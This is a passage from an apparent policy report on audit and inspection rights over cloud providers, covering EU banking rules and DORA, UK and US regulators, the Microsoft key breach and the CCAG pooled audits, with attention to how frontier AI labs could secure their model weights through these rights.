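A tour of Microsoft's data centers would not have revealed that a consumer signing key from 2016 was still active. An auditor with access to the key records could have spotted it by asking for the age of every active signing key. But Microsoft's 2025 terms exclude systems that are not involved in the customer's service, and before the intrusion nobody at Microsoft knew that a consumer key could open a government mailbox. Under similar terms, Microsoft would probably have told an auditor working for the State Department that consumer keys were out of scope. Finding the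 flaw itself would have required testing the login software.

The State Department caught the intruders with its own logs. It had paid for a premium licence that recorded each access to a mailbox, and its security staff had written an alert for unusual patterns. The Commerce Department had no such licence, so when it asked for records of what the intruders had done, Microsoft could supply only some of them because it had not collected the detailed logs. The board recommended that providers give customers free logs of all access to their business data, including access by the provider itself, retained for at least six months. Such logs can expose an intruder within days, which a yearly inspection cannot do. An inspection is more useful before a theft, because an old key leaves no trace in the customer's logs until someone misuses it.

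The board's inquiry also shows the value of being able to ask follow-up questions. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the group had probably obtained the key. By November it had acknowledged to the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. For those four months, customers who relied on the published account knew less than the board did. Even the board could not learn how the theft happened, because Microsoft did not know. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs needed to determine the cause. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credited Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort to replace outdated systems and improve its basic security.

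### The engineers behind the escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The arrangement was already years old at the time of the board's report, which did not mention it. The department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands for them.

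An engineer would request maintenance, meet an escort on a video call and send the commands, which the escort then typed or pasted into the government's system. Many escorts could not judge what the commands did. One staffing company advertised the escort job at $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but technical skills were only preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft staff in China. Microsoft said that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems and that it reviewed requests internally. Nobody has shown that an engineer used the arrangement for an attack.

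Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government but declined to share the wording, citing the security risk of publishing it. The next month, ProPublica obtained a security plan Microsoft had submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, several paragraphs explained that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel". The plan did not mention that these people included foreign engineers in China, or that the escorts could work for a staffing company. The Defense Department's IT agency had accepted the plan. Microsoft's security concern may have been genuine, but confidentiality also kept outsiders from noticing these omissions.

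Microsoft also hired and paid an outside firm, Kratos, to carry out the government-required assessments. It demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not tell ProPublica whether its assessors knew that some of the unscreened personnel were foreign. It strongly rejected a former Microsoft employee's claim that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, partly blamed the failure on nobody "asking the perfect question".

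An inspector in the data hall would have seen nothing unusual, because the engineers and the escorts worked remotely. An auditor could have learned much more by sampling the maintenance requests, and would have chosen which cases to examine, whereas the provider chooses them in a demonstration. If one request in ten came from China, an auditor who picked 20 at random and asked where each engineer worked would have an 88% chance of finding at least one from China. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would fall to 18%, and the auditor would need a larger sample.

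Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's systems after the first report. In September 2025, ProPublica reported that the department now allowed only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems and required the escorts who supervise foreign workers to understand the technology. To check compliance with either rule, an auditor would need the maintenance requests and records of the escorts' qualifications, and staffing companies may hold some of those records.

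## Audit rights that European financial rules put into cloud contracts

Some American banks told the Treasury that European banks found audit rights easier to get because European regulators required them. The European rules mostly work by giving the bank the duty to get these rights into its contract. A provider can refuse an audit clause, but a bank that signs without one has to answer to its supervisor, so a provider that wants banks as customers has to offer the clause. The duty also helps the bank negotiate, because its lawyers can truthfully say they have no authority to give the clause up.

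Two sets of rules matter for cloud contracts. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervisors, issued its *Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* in 2019. These guidelines are weaker than a statute, but banks must make every effort to follow them. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation that binds financial firms directly, has governed their technology suppliers.

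The strictest terms in both DORA and the 2019 guidelines apply only to critical or important functions, meaning activities whose failure would seriously harm the firm. These include a bank's payment system but almost certainly not the app its staff use to book desks. Much of DORA's design comes from the guidelines, so the best place to start is section 13.3 of the guidelines (paragraphs 85 to 97), which covers access and audits.

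### Full access for critical or important functions

Paragraph 85 requires every outsourcing contract to let the bank's internal auditors review the outsourced function. When the function is critical or important, paragraph 87 requires the provider to give the bank, its regulators and anyone either of them appoints full access to the relevant premises, including head offices and operation centres. They must also have access to the devices, systems, networks, information and data used to provide the service, and to the provider's staff and external auditors. The provider must also grant them "unrestricted rights of inspection and auditing" related to the outsourcing.

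Paragraph 87 gives auditors wider access than the hyperscalers' ordinary terms. It lets them question the provider's staff, which Microsoft's standard addendum does not provide for. It also covers head offices, which matters because the people who manage a cloud provider's passwords and keys may not work in its data centers.

The "unrestricted" audit right in paragraph 87 covers only audits related to the outsourced service. Microsoft could therefore have called its old consumer signing key out of scope until someone discovered that the key also gave access to enterprise accounts.

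Paragraph 89 bars the contract, and any other agreement between the parties, from impeding or limiting the use of these rights. Without this rule, a provider could grant full access in one clause and remove most of it through a visitor policy.

For functions that are not critical or important, paragraph 88 lets the bank decide how much access it needs based on the risk. The bank should consider the nature of the function, how far its use could grow, how long the contract runs, and what a failure would do to its operations and reputation. It should also consider that a function can become critical later. For example, a bank might first use a cloud service for test data and move its payments there two years later, so it has reason to negotiate the audit clause at the start.

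Paragraph 86 requires every outsourcing contract, regardless of this distinction, to refer to the supervisors' powers to gather information and investigate. The law already gives supervisors these powers over providers in the EU, so the clause mainly prevents later disputes. If the provider is elsewhere, the contract itself has to secure the powers.

### When a bank can rely on reports and joint audits

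A bank with these rights does not have to visit every data center. Paragraph 90 lets it set the frequency and subject of its audits according to risk. Paragraph 91 lets it use pooled audits, as well as certificates and reports from the provider, but the bank is still responsible for the result.

Under paragraph 92, a bank should not, over time, rely only on certificates and reports for critical or important functions. The EBA did not specify a number of years. It added, in the report accompanying the final guidelines, quoted by Out-Law, that banks cannot rely exclusively on a provider's internal audit function on an ongoing basis, "at least for critical or important functions".

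Paragraph 93 sets eight conditions for using the provider's paperwork. The bank must be satisfied with the audit plan and the auditor's competence. The report and its later editions must cover the systems and controls that the bank has identified as key. The audit must follow recognised standards and test whether the controls worked in practice, which a SOC 2 Type 1 report does not do. The bank must assess the report properly and check that it is not out of date. It must also have a contractual right to request a wider scope, within reason, and keep the right to audit critical or important functions itself, at its own discretion.

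In the example of the departed technician, a bank could decide that cancelling a leaver's badge within a day is a key control. If the provider's SOC 2 report did not include a test of this control, the bank could ask for one in the next report, which would also benefit every other customer that reads it. The next report might be months away, but the bank would still be entitled to send someone to check the badge list now.

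The EBA gives a reasonable answer to the hyperscalers' complaint about repeated tours by letting a bank use a shared report if the bank decides that it covers what the bank needs to know. Most of the eight conditions would be easy for a provider to satisfy on paper. The last is harder to accept because the provider doesn't make the final decision on whether the report was good enough.

### Tests, notice and other tenants

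Under paragraph 94, banks should, where relevant, be able to penetration-test the security measures protecting the outsourced function. The paragraph does not specify how far into a shared cloud the testers may go.

Paragraph 95 requires reasonable notice before a planned visit, except in an emergency or crisis, or when notice would make the audit ineffective. The second exception is useful when checking for problems such as old badges or a propped-open door, which a site manager can fix with a week's warning. The EBA did not define "reasonable", so a contract still needs to specify the number of days.

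Under paragraph 96, auditors working in an environment shared by several customers must take care to avoid or reduce risks to the other customers, including slower service, unavailable data and breaches of confidentiality. This affects how the auditor works but gives the provider no general right to refuse the audit. Paragraph 97 requires the bank to verify that its auditors, and the employees who read the provider's certificates, have the skills for a technically complex service such as cloud. Someone who doesn't know the difference between a hypervisor and a management controller will probably not notice if a report omits one of them.

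### The fight over "unrestricted"

Many of these terms come from recommendations on cloud outsourcing that the EBA finalised in December 2017. Out-Law's *EBA backs 'pooled audits' for banks in new cloud outsourcing guidance* described the draft, which required banks to guarantee regulators full access to the provider's premises and systems. Banks could meet their own audit requirement by taking part in pooled audits or, under certain conditions, by relying on certificates and reports.

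The draft also let the bank and the provider agree on another way to get a similar level of assurance if an audit technique endangered another client's environment. Luke Scanlon of Pinsent Masons, which publishes Out-Law, criticised the draft for not considering the disruption or security risks of a regulator's visit.

In 2018 the EBA proposed to fold the cloud recommendations into general guidelines for all outsourcing, and banks objected. One industry response, published as the EBA's *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines on outsourcing*, criticized the word "unrestricted". The respondent agreed that banks needed audit rights over critical services, but argued that unrestricted access for any outsourcing would be impractical and create security risks, especially at cloud providers with many customers. The respondent proposed "necessary and effective" rights instead, noting that British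 rules provided for "effective access" and American guidance for a right to audit and to require repairs.

The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments on EBA Draft Guidelines on Outsourcing Arrangements* (2018) made the more practical complaint, on behalf of more than 1,700 banks, that large suppliers might refuse unrestricted access. The committee doubted that individual banks could control companies such as Microsoft and SAP through banking regulation, and thought supervisors should monitor the large cloud providers directly. It also asked for standard contract clauses so that each bank would not have to negotiate the same terms alone.

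Banks lobbied against the audit right in the EBA's draft because the draft required them to obtain it but gave them no way to make a supplier agree. A bank whose supplier refused would have to give up the service or explain itself to its supervisor. The committee also worried that banks would replace suppliers whose contracts had caused no trouble so far, and that the new suppliers might accept the audit clause but do the job worse.

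The banks won some relief in the final text. The EBA postponed the start by three months, as Simmons & Simmons' *EBA Final Guidelines on Outsourcing* noted. It also applied the lighter, risk-based rule to functions that were not critical or important, but kept "unrestricted" audit rights for those that were. The new guidelines replaced the cloud recommendations on 30 September 2019, according to Ganado's *EBA/GL/2019/02* (2019).

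The EBA was right to keep the word. If a contract gave only "necessary" access, the bank and the provider could dispute what is necessary, and the provider knows more about that than the bank. A bank investigating three unexplained restarts can't show that it needs the management controllers' logs until it has seen them. But the German banks were also right that a duty on each bank does little to help a small bank whose supplier won't negotiate.

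### What DORA changed

DORA moved the main audit terms for technology services from guidelines into binding law. Under Article 28, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), a financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations whatever it outsources. It also requires firms to decide the frequency and subject of audits in advance, according to risk, and to verify that auditors of complex services have the right skills. Firms must be able to end the contract in several situations, including when the provider commits a significant breach or has proven weaknesses in managing technology risk.

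Article 30 sets the required contract terms. For technology that supports a critical or important function, Advisera's *Article 30* requires "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the firm, anyone it appoints and its regulator. They may also copy relevant documents on site if those documents are critical to the provider's operations. A provider that bars all copying and lets customers read such documents only in a supervised room would therefore have trouble meeting this term. Neither other contracts nor "implementation policies" may interfere with these rights.

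For less important technology services, DORA requires narrower audit rights than the 2019 guidelines. Article 30 requires the provider to cooperate with the firm's regulators in every case, but it requires the contract to give the firm its own audit rights only for services that support critical or important functions. A bank can still ask for audit rights over a desk-booking app, but Article 30 does not oblige the provider to grant them.

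Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* (2024) reproduces a supplementary regulation that sets nearly the same conditions for certificates and reports as paragraph 93. Firms must not rely solely on these documents over time, and must have the contractual right to carry out individual and pooled audits at their discretion. They must also use these rights "in line with the agreed frequency". A provider might read that phrase as a cap on all audits, including those after an intrusion. The bank could answer that such a cap restricts a right that is unrestricted under Article 30, but an express exception for suspected incidents would be safer.

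| Issue | EBA's cloud draft, 2017 | EBA guidelines, 2019 | DORA, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by the bank itself | Some freedom over how to provide for it | Unrestricted for critical or important functions, by risk for others | Unrestricted for critical or important functions |
| Relying on reports | Allowed on conditions | Allowed on conditions, but not as the only check over time for critical or important functions | The same, for critical or important functions |
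| Risk to other customers | Agree on another way to get similar assurance | Avoid or reduce the risk | Right to agree on "alternative assurance levels" |
| Visits by the bank without notice | In an emergency or crisis | Also when notice would make the audit ineffective | Left largely to the contract |

### Alternative assurance levels

DORA's main concession to shared clouds is the right "to agree on alternative assurance levels if other clients' rights are affected". The EBA's 2017 draft contained a similar idea. For example, an independent auditor might read a shared log on the bank's behalf, or the provider might run a disruptive test on an identical system that nobody else is using.

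The wording leaves some doubt about when a contract needs this term. Article 30 lists it as a separate item, which suggests that every contract for a critical function should contain it, but a term about substitutes seems pointless if the firm never has to accept one. In August 2023 someone asked the EU's supervisors whether the parties could leave the term out if the provider had already granted unrestricted access with no exception for other customers. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, published the question but rejected it because it sought "to reinterpret the regulation" (EIOPA, 2023).

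A cautious bank will include both. More importantly, the bank has a right to *agree*, which most naturally means that a provider cannot decide alone that a certificate is good enough. If the parties can't agree on a substitute, the unrestricted right remains in the contract, although the bank might need a court to enforce it. The condition about other clients must also be met, so a provider could not use it to keep a bank out of a building where the bank is the only customer, or to withhold records that name nobody else.

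The German banks' request for standard clauses has had less success. Under Article 30(4), firms and providers must consider using standard clauses that public authorities have written. In September 2024 someone asked which authorities would write them, and EIOPA (2024) listed that question as rejected too. Without official clauses, the largest providers' lawyers will usually write the first draft.

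### What remains of the 2019 guidelines

The 2019 guidelines covered both technology and other services, so for a time banks had two overlapping sets of rules for the same cloud contract. On 18 September 2026 the EBA separated them by publishing new guidelines on third-party risk that cover only services other than technology. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) reported at the start of October that the new guidelines had no effective date yet. The old guidelines end when the new ones take effect, and banks then have two years to bring existing contracts for critical or important functions into compliance.

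DORA is already the text to follow for a cloud contract. Section 13.3 still helps to explain where DORA's terms came from, and contracts that banks signed before 2025 may follow its wording. Once the EBA repeals it, the EBA will have no general outsourcing guidelines for technology services.

Some services combine technology with other work, as when a company moves a bank's cash and tracks the vans with its own software. According to PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements*, the EBA's 2025 draft left the bank to decide which rules apply by judging whether the technology is material to the service. Morrison Foerster expects this to remain difficult under the final version. Cloud server rental is much easier to classify because the service itself consists of technology.

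The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, published a guide to cloud outsourcing in July 2025. The guide explains how the ECB understands DORA and what it considers good practice. It adds no binding rules, but a large bank that departs from it should expect questions from its supervisors. DORA also lets EU supervisors inspect the most critical providers themselves. The German banks had asked for something close to this in 2018.

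### Limits that leave the right in place

A contract can grant every right in paragraph 87 and still make an audit very hard to carry out. In their November 2018 guidance on cloud outsourcing, Germany's central bank and its financial supervisor, BaFin, objected to contracts that restrict audit rights indirectly, and gave examples.

BaFin objected to the staged procedure, in which the bank must first rely on the provider's reports and certificates before it may carry out its own audit. It also objected to clauses that require the bank to attend special training before it gets information, allow an audit only if it is commercially reasonable, or limit the bank to what it can see through the provider's online management console. It objected to limits on the time and staff for an audit as well, but accepted visits during normal business hours with advance notice.

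BaFin objected to contracts that require a bank to read reports before it can inspect, but not to a bank choosing to read them first. A sensible bank will usually do so, because a report costs less than a visit and may contain the information it needs. Having the choice matters most after an intrusion, when the period covered by the latest report may have ended months before the incident, as it did for the lab with the restarting servers.

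That lab's weak clause lets the provider reject the auditor and delay agreement on the audit's scope. Those powers would also be hard to defend, because they limit the "effective exercise" of a right that DORA protects. A fee is harder to judge, because neither the 2019 guidelines nor Article 30 specifies who pays for an audit. A charge for staff time seems fair, unless it is high enough to deter audits altogether.

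### What the hyperscalers conceded to banks

The hyperscalers' standard terms do not meet these rules. AWS can decline a customer's request to audit its European Sovereign Cloud. Google ties inspections to privacy law, and Microsoft refers the customer to the reports first, the staged procedure BaFin objected to. A bank that ran its payment system in any of these clouds under those terms alone would face objections from its supervisor.

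All three companies therefore offer regulated financial customers supplementary terms. Google has published a paragraph-by-paragraph comparison of its financial contract with the EBA guidelines. In it, Google says it grants audit, access and information rights to regulated firms, their supervisors and anyone either of them appoints, including visits to the premises it uses for the service. It also says the contract requires no steps before a bank can use these rights and sets no fixed number of audits. These terms address almost every point BaFin raised. Google keeps a condition about its other customers and works with the auditing bank to limit disruption to them.

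Microsoft calls its supplement the Financial Services Amendment. Microsoft's compliance checklists for financial institutions describe a direct right for the customer's regulator to examine its online services. The regulator can visit the premises, meet Microsoft's staff and external auditors, and see the related records. For customers, the checklists give much attention to a compliance programme in which they can question Microsoft's experts and discuss audit results. Such a programme is useful, but a bank still needs its own right of inspection in the contract to satisfy Article 30.

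AWS also has an addendum for regulated financial customers, which it provides on request. This makes it harder for anyone else to see what AWS accepted.

The concessions are substantial, because companies that told the Treasury that data center audits were hard to accommodate at scale have agreed to admit a whole class of customers. The commentary and the checklists describe what a bank may ask for, but not how long it waits for an answer or how much of the log it gets. They also don't show that a small bank gets the same treatment as a large one. DORA requires the same contract term for both, though its rules are meant to be applied in proportion to a firm's size and risk, and a small bank may have no one who could carry out the audit.

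Providers can probably grant banks broad audit rights in their contracts without facing many audits. Banks are a small share of a hyperscaler's customers, few of them will use the right often, and pooled audits reduce the number of visits further.

### Customers outside finance

A frontier lab cannot claim these terms. DORA applies to a list of financial firms, including banks, insurers, payment companies and investment firms. Article 30 sets out what those firms' contracts must contain and gives no rights to a provider's other customers. A hospital or power company may have its own security laws to follow, and Article 28 of the GDPR applies to any customer with personal data, but none of these customers can use DORA to demand the bank's clause. The supplementary terms are also for regulated financial customers, so a lab can't simply opt in to them.

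A lab can ask for the same audit clause that banks get. A provider that has already admitted banks' auditors has drafted the clause, trained staff to receive visitors and worked out how to protect other tenants, so it would struggle to tell a lab that this is impossible. It could still object that the lab has no supervisor to satisfy or is a competitor, and the lab would then have to rely on how much it spends with the provider for bargaining power.

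These rules may also affect a lab that supplies a bank. Suppose a bank uses a lab's model to decide which payments to block as fraudulent, and treats this as a critical function. The lab is then the bank's supplier, and the company that hosts the model is the lab's subcontractor. Under paragraph 79 of the 2019 guidelines, a bank should accept a subcontractor only if it grants the bank and its regulator the same access and audit rights as the main supplier does. A 2025 regulation under DORA sets a similar condition for subcontractors that support critical or important functions.

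The lab would therefore have to get its host to admit the bank's auditors, and could give the host a legal reason for doing so. The right would belong to the bank and would cover the machines that serve the bank's payments, but not the cluster where the lab trains its next model. The serving machines also hold a copy of the model weights, so who can log in to them is one of the things the lab most needs to know. The lab can ask in its contract with the bank to see what the auditors find when they check this.

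## Inspections of cloud providers by financial regulators

A bank's audit clause also lets the bank's regulator into the provider's premises. In the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, public authorities can inspect a provider under their own legal powers, without relying on a customer's contract. One such inspection can cover a service that thousands of financial firms share.

### How the EU chooses providers

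Three EU agencies run DORA's oversight of technology providers: the EBA for banks, EIOPA for insurers, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for financial markets. They designate the providers they consider critical, using the four criteria in Article 31 of DORA, in the text published by the Council of the EU: how much harm a large failure would do to financial services, how important the provider's financial customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor also counts, so a company could be designated without having a bank as a direct customer.

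The agencies collected the data from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They published the first list on 18 November 2025. ICTTF's *DORA*, a post on a professional community's blog, reproduces its 19 names:

- **Cloud and software:** AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP
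- **IT services:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services
- **Telecoms:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- **Financial data and software:** Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk
- **Data centers:** Equinix and InterXion

The list of providers that EU inspectors can examine directly includes Equinix and InterXion, which rent out space in their data centers, but not CoreWeave. A lab whose neocloud rents from Equinix or InterXion needs a flow-down clause to inspect that company.

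A provider from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation, or financial firms may no longer use it. A provider can also apply to be designated. EBA's *DORA oversight* puts the application fee at €50,000 and says the agencies will answer within six months.

### What the overseer can demand

The provider's lead overseer is whichever of the three agencies covers the sector with the largest share of the assets of the provider's financial customers. It works with a joint examination team that includes staff from national supervisors. More than 50 authorities from 27 countries take part in the system as a whole, according to Banco de España, Spain's central bank.

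The overseer draws up a yearly plan for each provider. It assesses the continuity of the service, the confidentiality of data, the physical security of data centers, and the provider's own tests and audits. It can start gathering evidence with a request for information under Article 37. The provider may decline a "simple request", but anything it sends must not be misleading. The provider must answer a formal decision, in which the overseer can demand contracts, incident reports, security audit reports and information about subcontractors.

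In a general investigation under Article 38, the team can examine records, take certified copies, request records of telephone and data traffic, and summon the provider's representatives to explain the team's findings. It can also interview anyone else who agrees. If the team were investigating the departed technician, it could copy the badge log, ask the provider why the badge still worked, and interview the contractor that had employed the technician, if the contractor agreed.

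Article 39 adds the power to enter any of the provider's business premises and to seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. The notice rules match those in the EBA's 2019 guidelines, so inspectors can arrive unannounced if notice would defeat the purpose of the inspection. Inspections cover systems used for the services that financial firms receive, and systems that contribute to those services, which could include a central login system that holds no bank's data.

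### Premises outside the EU

American cloud services have many of their people and machines in the United States, where these powers are much weaker. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries.

Under Article 36, the overseer may inspect a site outside the EU only if it cannot do its job through the EU subsidiary or at EU premises. The inspection must directly concern services to EU financial firms. The provider must consent, and the local authority must not object.

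| Power | At EU premises | At premises elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Enter and inspect | Yes | With consent and no local objection |
| Examine and copy records | Yes | On the same conditions |
| Interview people who agree | Yes | On the same conditions |
| Summon the provider's representatives | Yes | No |
| Request telephone and data traffic records | Yes | No |
| Seal premises or records | Yes | No |

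If the provider refuses consent, the overseer has to work from the documents it already has. It must record what it could not check and account for this in its recommendations. A fine seems unlikely, because DORA allows the provider to refuse.

### Fines and recommendations

Inside the EU, the overseer can fine a provider that withholds information or opposes an inspection, but only after giving it at least 30 days to comply. The fine accrues daily for up to six months, at no more than 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover. For a provider with an annual turnover of €365 billion, or €1 billion a day, the limit would be €10 million a day and about €1.8 billion in total, or 0.5% of its annual turnover.

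DORA sets no fine for weak security, so if the inspection team finds that nobody cancels the badges of departing staff, the overseer can only recommend a fix. The overseer has three months after an inspection to issue its recommendations, and the provider then has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. The provider's reply may therefore come about five months after the inspection. The overseer can fine a provider that won't report what it has done about a recommendation, but not one that openly rejects it.

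FMA's *DORA*, from the Austrian financial regulator, points out that a cloud provider needs no licence, so regulators have none to withdraw. Instead, they put pressure on the provider's customers. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend a service or end their contracts. This threat would alarm any provider, but it is hard to carry out. The agencies designate a provider partly because its customers would struggle to replace it, and supervisors must consider whether cutting it off would endanger those customers' operations.

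### The first year of oversight

DORA's oversight system has been fully operational since January 2026, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). The European Supervisory Authorities' *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (2025) scheduled the first full yearly cycle for 2026, including initial examinations that could lead to recommendations. Outsiders will find the results hard to follow because DORA does not require the overseer to publish its recommendations. The providers pay for all of the oversight through fees, which the agencies planned to start collecting in 2026, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

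The agencies have also begun to look at AI developers. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) describes a statement of 31 July in which they called for supervisors to take a consistent, risk-based approach. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). There is no timetable, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list.

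A designated lab would have to admit inspectors itself. The overseer could also demand information about the companies that run the lab's servers, which the lab would need its host's help to provide. The lab could cite this need when asking its host to cooperate, but it would still need a contract term to oblige the host to help.

### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the Treasury designates these providers as critical third parties, generally on the recommendation of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). HM Treasury (2024) expected to take about six months to process each recommendation.

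The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no company until 13 July 2026, when the first designations, of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came into force (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). All four are also on the EU's list. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*), but the first four include no specialist AI developer.

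The regulators can obtain information, investigate and enter premises. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that they can require providers to test how they would cope with set scenarios, assess themselves and undergo expert reviews. Providers must also report incidents in stages, both to the regulators and to the financial firms affected. For a bank, these reports may be more useful than the inspections, because it receives them directly.

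An agreement between EU and UK authorities in January 2026 showed that their powers to inspect sites in each other's territory differ. EU inspectors need the provider's consent to visit a site in Britain, and the UK regulators can object. British inspectors must notify the EU agencies before visiting a site in the EU and tell them whether the provider has consented, but the agreement does not require that consent. They still have to deal with the national regulator there, according to Pinsent Masons' *DORA and UK inspection powers differ, EU-UK agreement highlights*.

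### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon

American regulators have had a similar power for much longer. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank regulators examine certain services that another company performs for a bank, much as if the bank performed them itself. The Act doesn't require the company to be on a list of critical providers. Regulators had long examined banks' technology suppliers, but their interest in directly overseeing companies that store banks' data was new in 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*.

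In April of that year, examiners from the Federal Reserve's Richmond branch visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. Most public information about the visit comes from The Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed people familiar with it. The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia* relayed that the examiners concentrated on Amazon's backup systems and its ability to withstand failures. An Amazon employee escorted them. They could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway* (2019).

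The regulators later asked for more documents. Banking Dive reported that Amazon resisted and demanded to know how they would store and use its data, who would have access to it and for how long. The questions were fair, but an examiner who can only read a document on the provider's laptop can't show it to a specialist at the office or compare it with next year's version. Under DORA, EU inspectors would also need Amazon's consent to enter that building, but once inside they would have the power to take copies.

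Around the time of the visit, a former Amazon employee was breaking into data that the bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud. American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon* reports that the examiners also regulated Capital One. They apparently knew nothing about the breach. It would be unfair to say that they missed it, because they had come to find out whether Amazon's service would survive a failure, and someone can steal data without interrupting a service.

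CIO Dive reported that two members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, cited the visit in a letter arguing that oversight of cloud providers was insufficient. A later Risk.net article, *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, described the visit as the first formal examination of a cloud provider and reported that the Federal Reserve was recruiting people to conduct more examinations at companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

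### What customers learn

Under DORA, national supervisors must tell the affected financial firms about the risks the overseer identifies in its recommendations. The firms must take these risks into account, but DORA gives them no right to see the evidence. For example, a bank might learn that its provider replaces signing keys too rarely without finding out which keys are old or whether anyone has misused one.

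A customer outside finance has no right to even that much. The overseer publicly names a provider that fails to respond to recommendations or gives an inadequate reason for rejecting them, but not one that accepts them all. A lab therefore can't tell a provider whose inspection found no faults from one that has privately agreed to fix twenty serious ones. There is much less reason to keep the faults secret once the provider has fixed them.

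A lab can still benefit from an inspection it never hears about, for example if the overseer persuades a hyperscaler to tighten the login system that its own staff use everywhere.

### Stability and secrecy

Financial regulators inspect cloud providers mainly to keep banks and payments running. The UK regime is explicitly limited to the resilience of services to UK financial firms. DORA also covers confidentiality and physical security, but its focus is likewise on the services that financial firms use. A dedicated cluster where a lab trains its models does not serve banks, so inspectors would probably not examine it unless it shared a badge system, administrator accounts or something similar with the machines that do.

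If someone copied a lab's model weights, no payment would fail, and a bank using the model would notice no difference. Preventing outages can even conflict with preventing theft. A regulator worried about outages wants important data copied to several places, so that a fire at one site doesn't stop the service, but every extra copy of a lab's weights is another that somebody could steal. An examiner could therefore approve of a backup system that the lab's own security staff would want to cut back.

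## Pooled audits by groups of customers

A pooled audit is a single audit of a cloud provider carried out jointly for several of its customers. It lets them share the work and see the evidence themselves, whereas a regulator that inspects a provider tells the provider's customers little about what it saw. European financial rules accept pooled audits as one way for a bank to use its audit rights. The best-documented pool is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), whose members are European banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms.

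### How the group began

CCAG started at Deutsche Börse, the company that runs the Frankfurt stock exchange. Its supervisors would let it move regulated work to American hyperscalers only if it had an unrestricted right to audit them and used that right. Tuffers, a co-founder of the company's cloud team, recalled in the talk *Agile with compliance* that when Deutsche Börse first asked an American provider for a full audit, this was "not compatible with their culture". The company was also too small to audit AWS or Microsoft alone. After workshops with the providers and its regulator, it formed the group with other financial firms.

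When the European Banking Authority (EBA) consulted on its cloud rules in 2017, one published response on behalf of financial firms called on-site audits a "red-line" for most cloud providers. It said customers found pooled audits hard to arrange and asked for the providers to run them instead. CISPE, an association of cloud providers, proposed in the EBA's *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* that providers and customers set the scope and method together, and that the customers then appoint and pay an outside auditor.

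CCAG gave the provider a smaller role and used its members' own auditors. According to *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)*, a 2018 presentation by Girg and Bahnemann, two Deutsche Börse managers, the group began in June 2017 and ran a pilot at AWS in the second half of that year. In the pilot, some firms did the fieldwork as "crew members", while others only helped plan it as "passengers". For its first full audit, of Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2018, the group accepted only crew members.

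### Joining an audit

A firm that wants to join an audit must be a regulated financial institution and a customer of the provider, with unrestricted audit rights already in its contract. It also has to supply at least one auditor and one legal contact, and pay its own costs, including travel. A member can bring in outside auditors to do its share of the work, but the group doesn't hire an audit firm on everyone's behalf.

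In the 2018 design, a general collaboration agreement let members discuss methods and plans, and a separate agreement for each audit set out who would do what. A firm that had signed only the general agreement could not see results about a particular provider. AWS now describes the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) as a not-for-profit association.

Before the audit can start, the provider has to confirm that each firm has the audit right and give each one a waiver from the confidentiality terms in its contract. Without the waiver, one bank's auditor could not show another bank what the provider had disclosed. A reluctant provider could hold up the whole audit at this point without denying anyone's rights, so a customer that expects to join a pool should have the waiver written into its contract from the start.

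### Choosing what to examine

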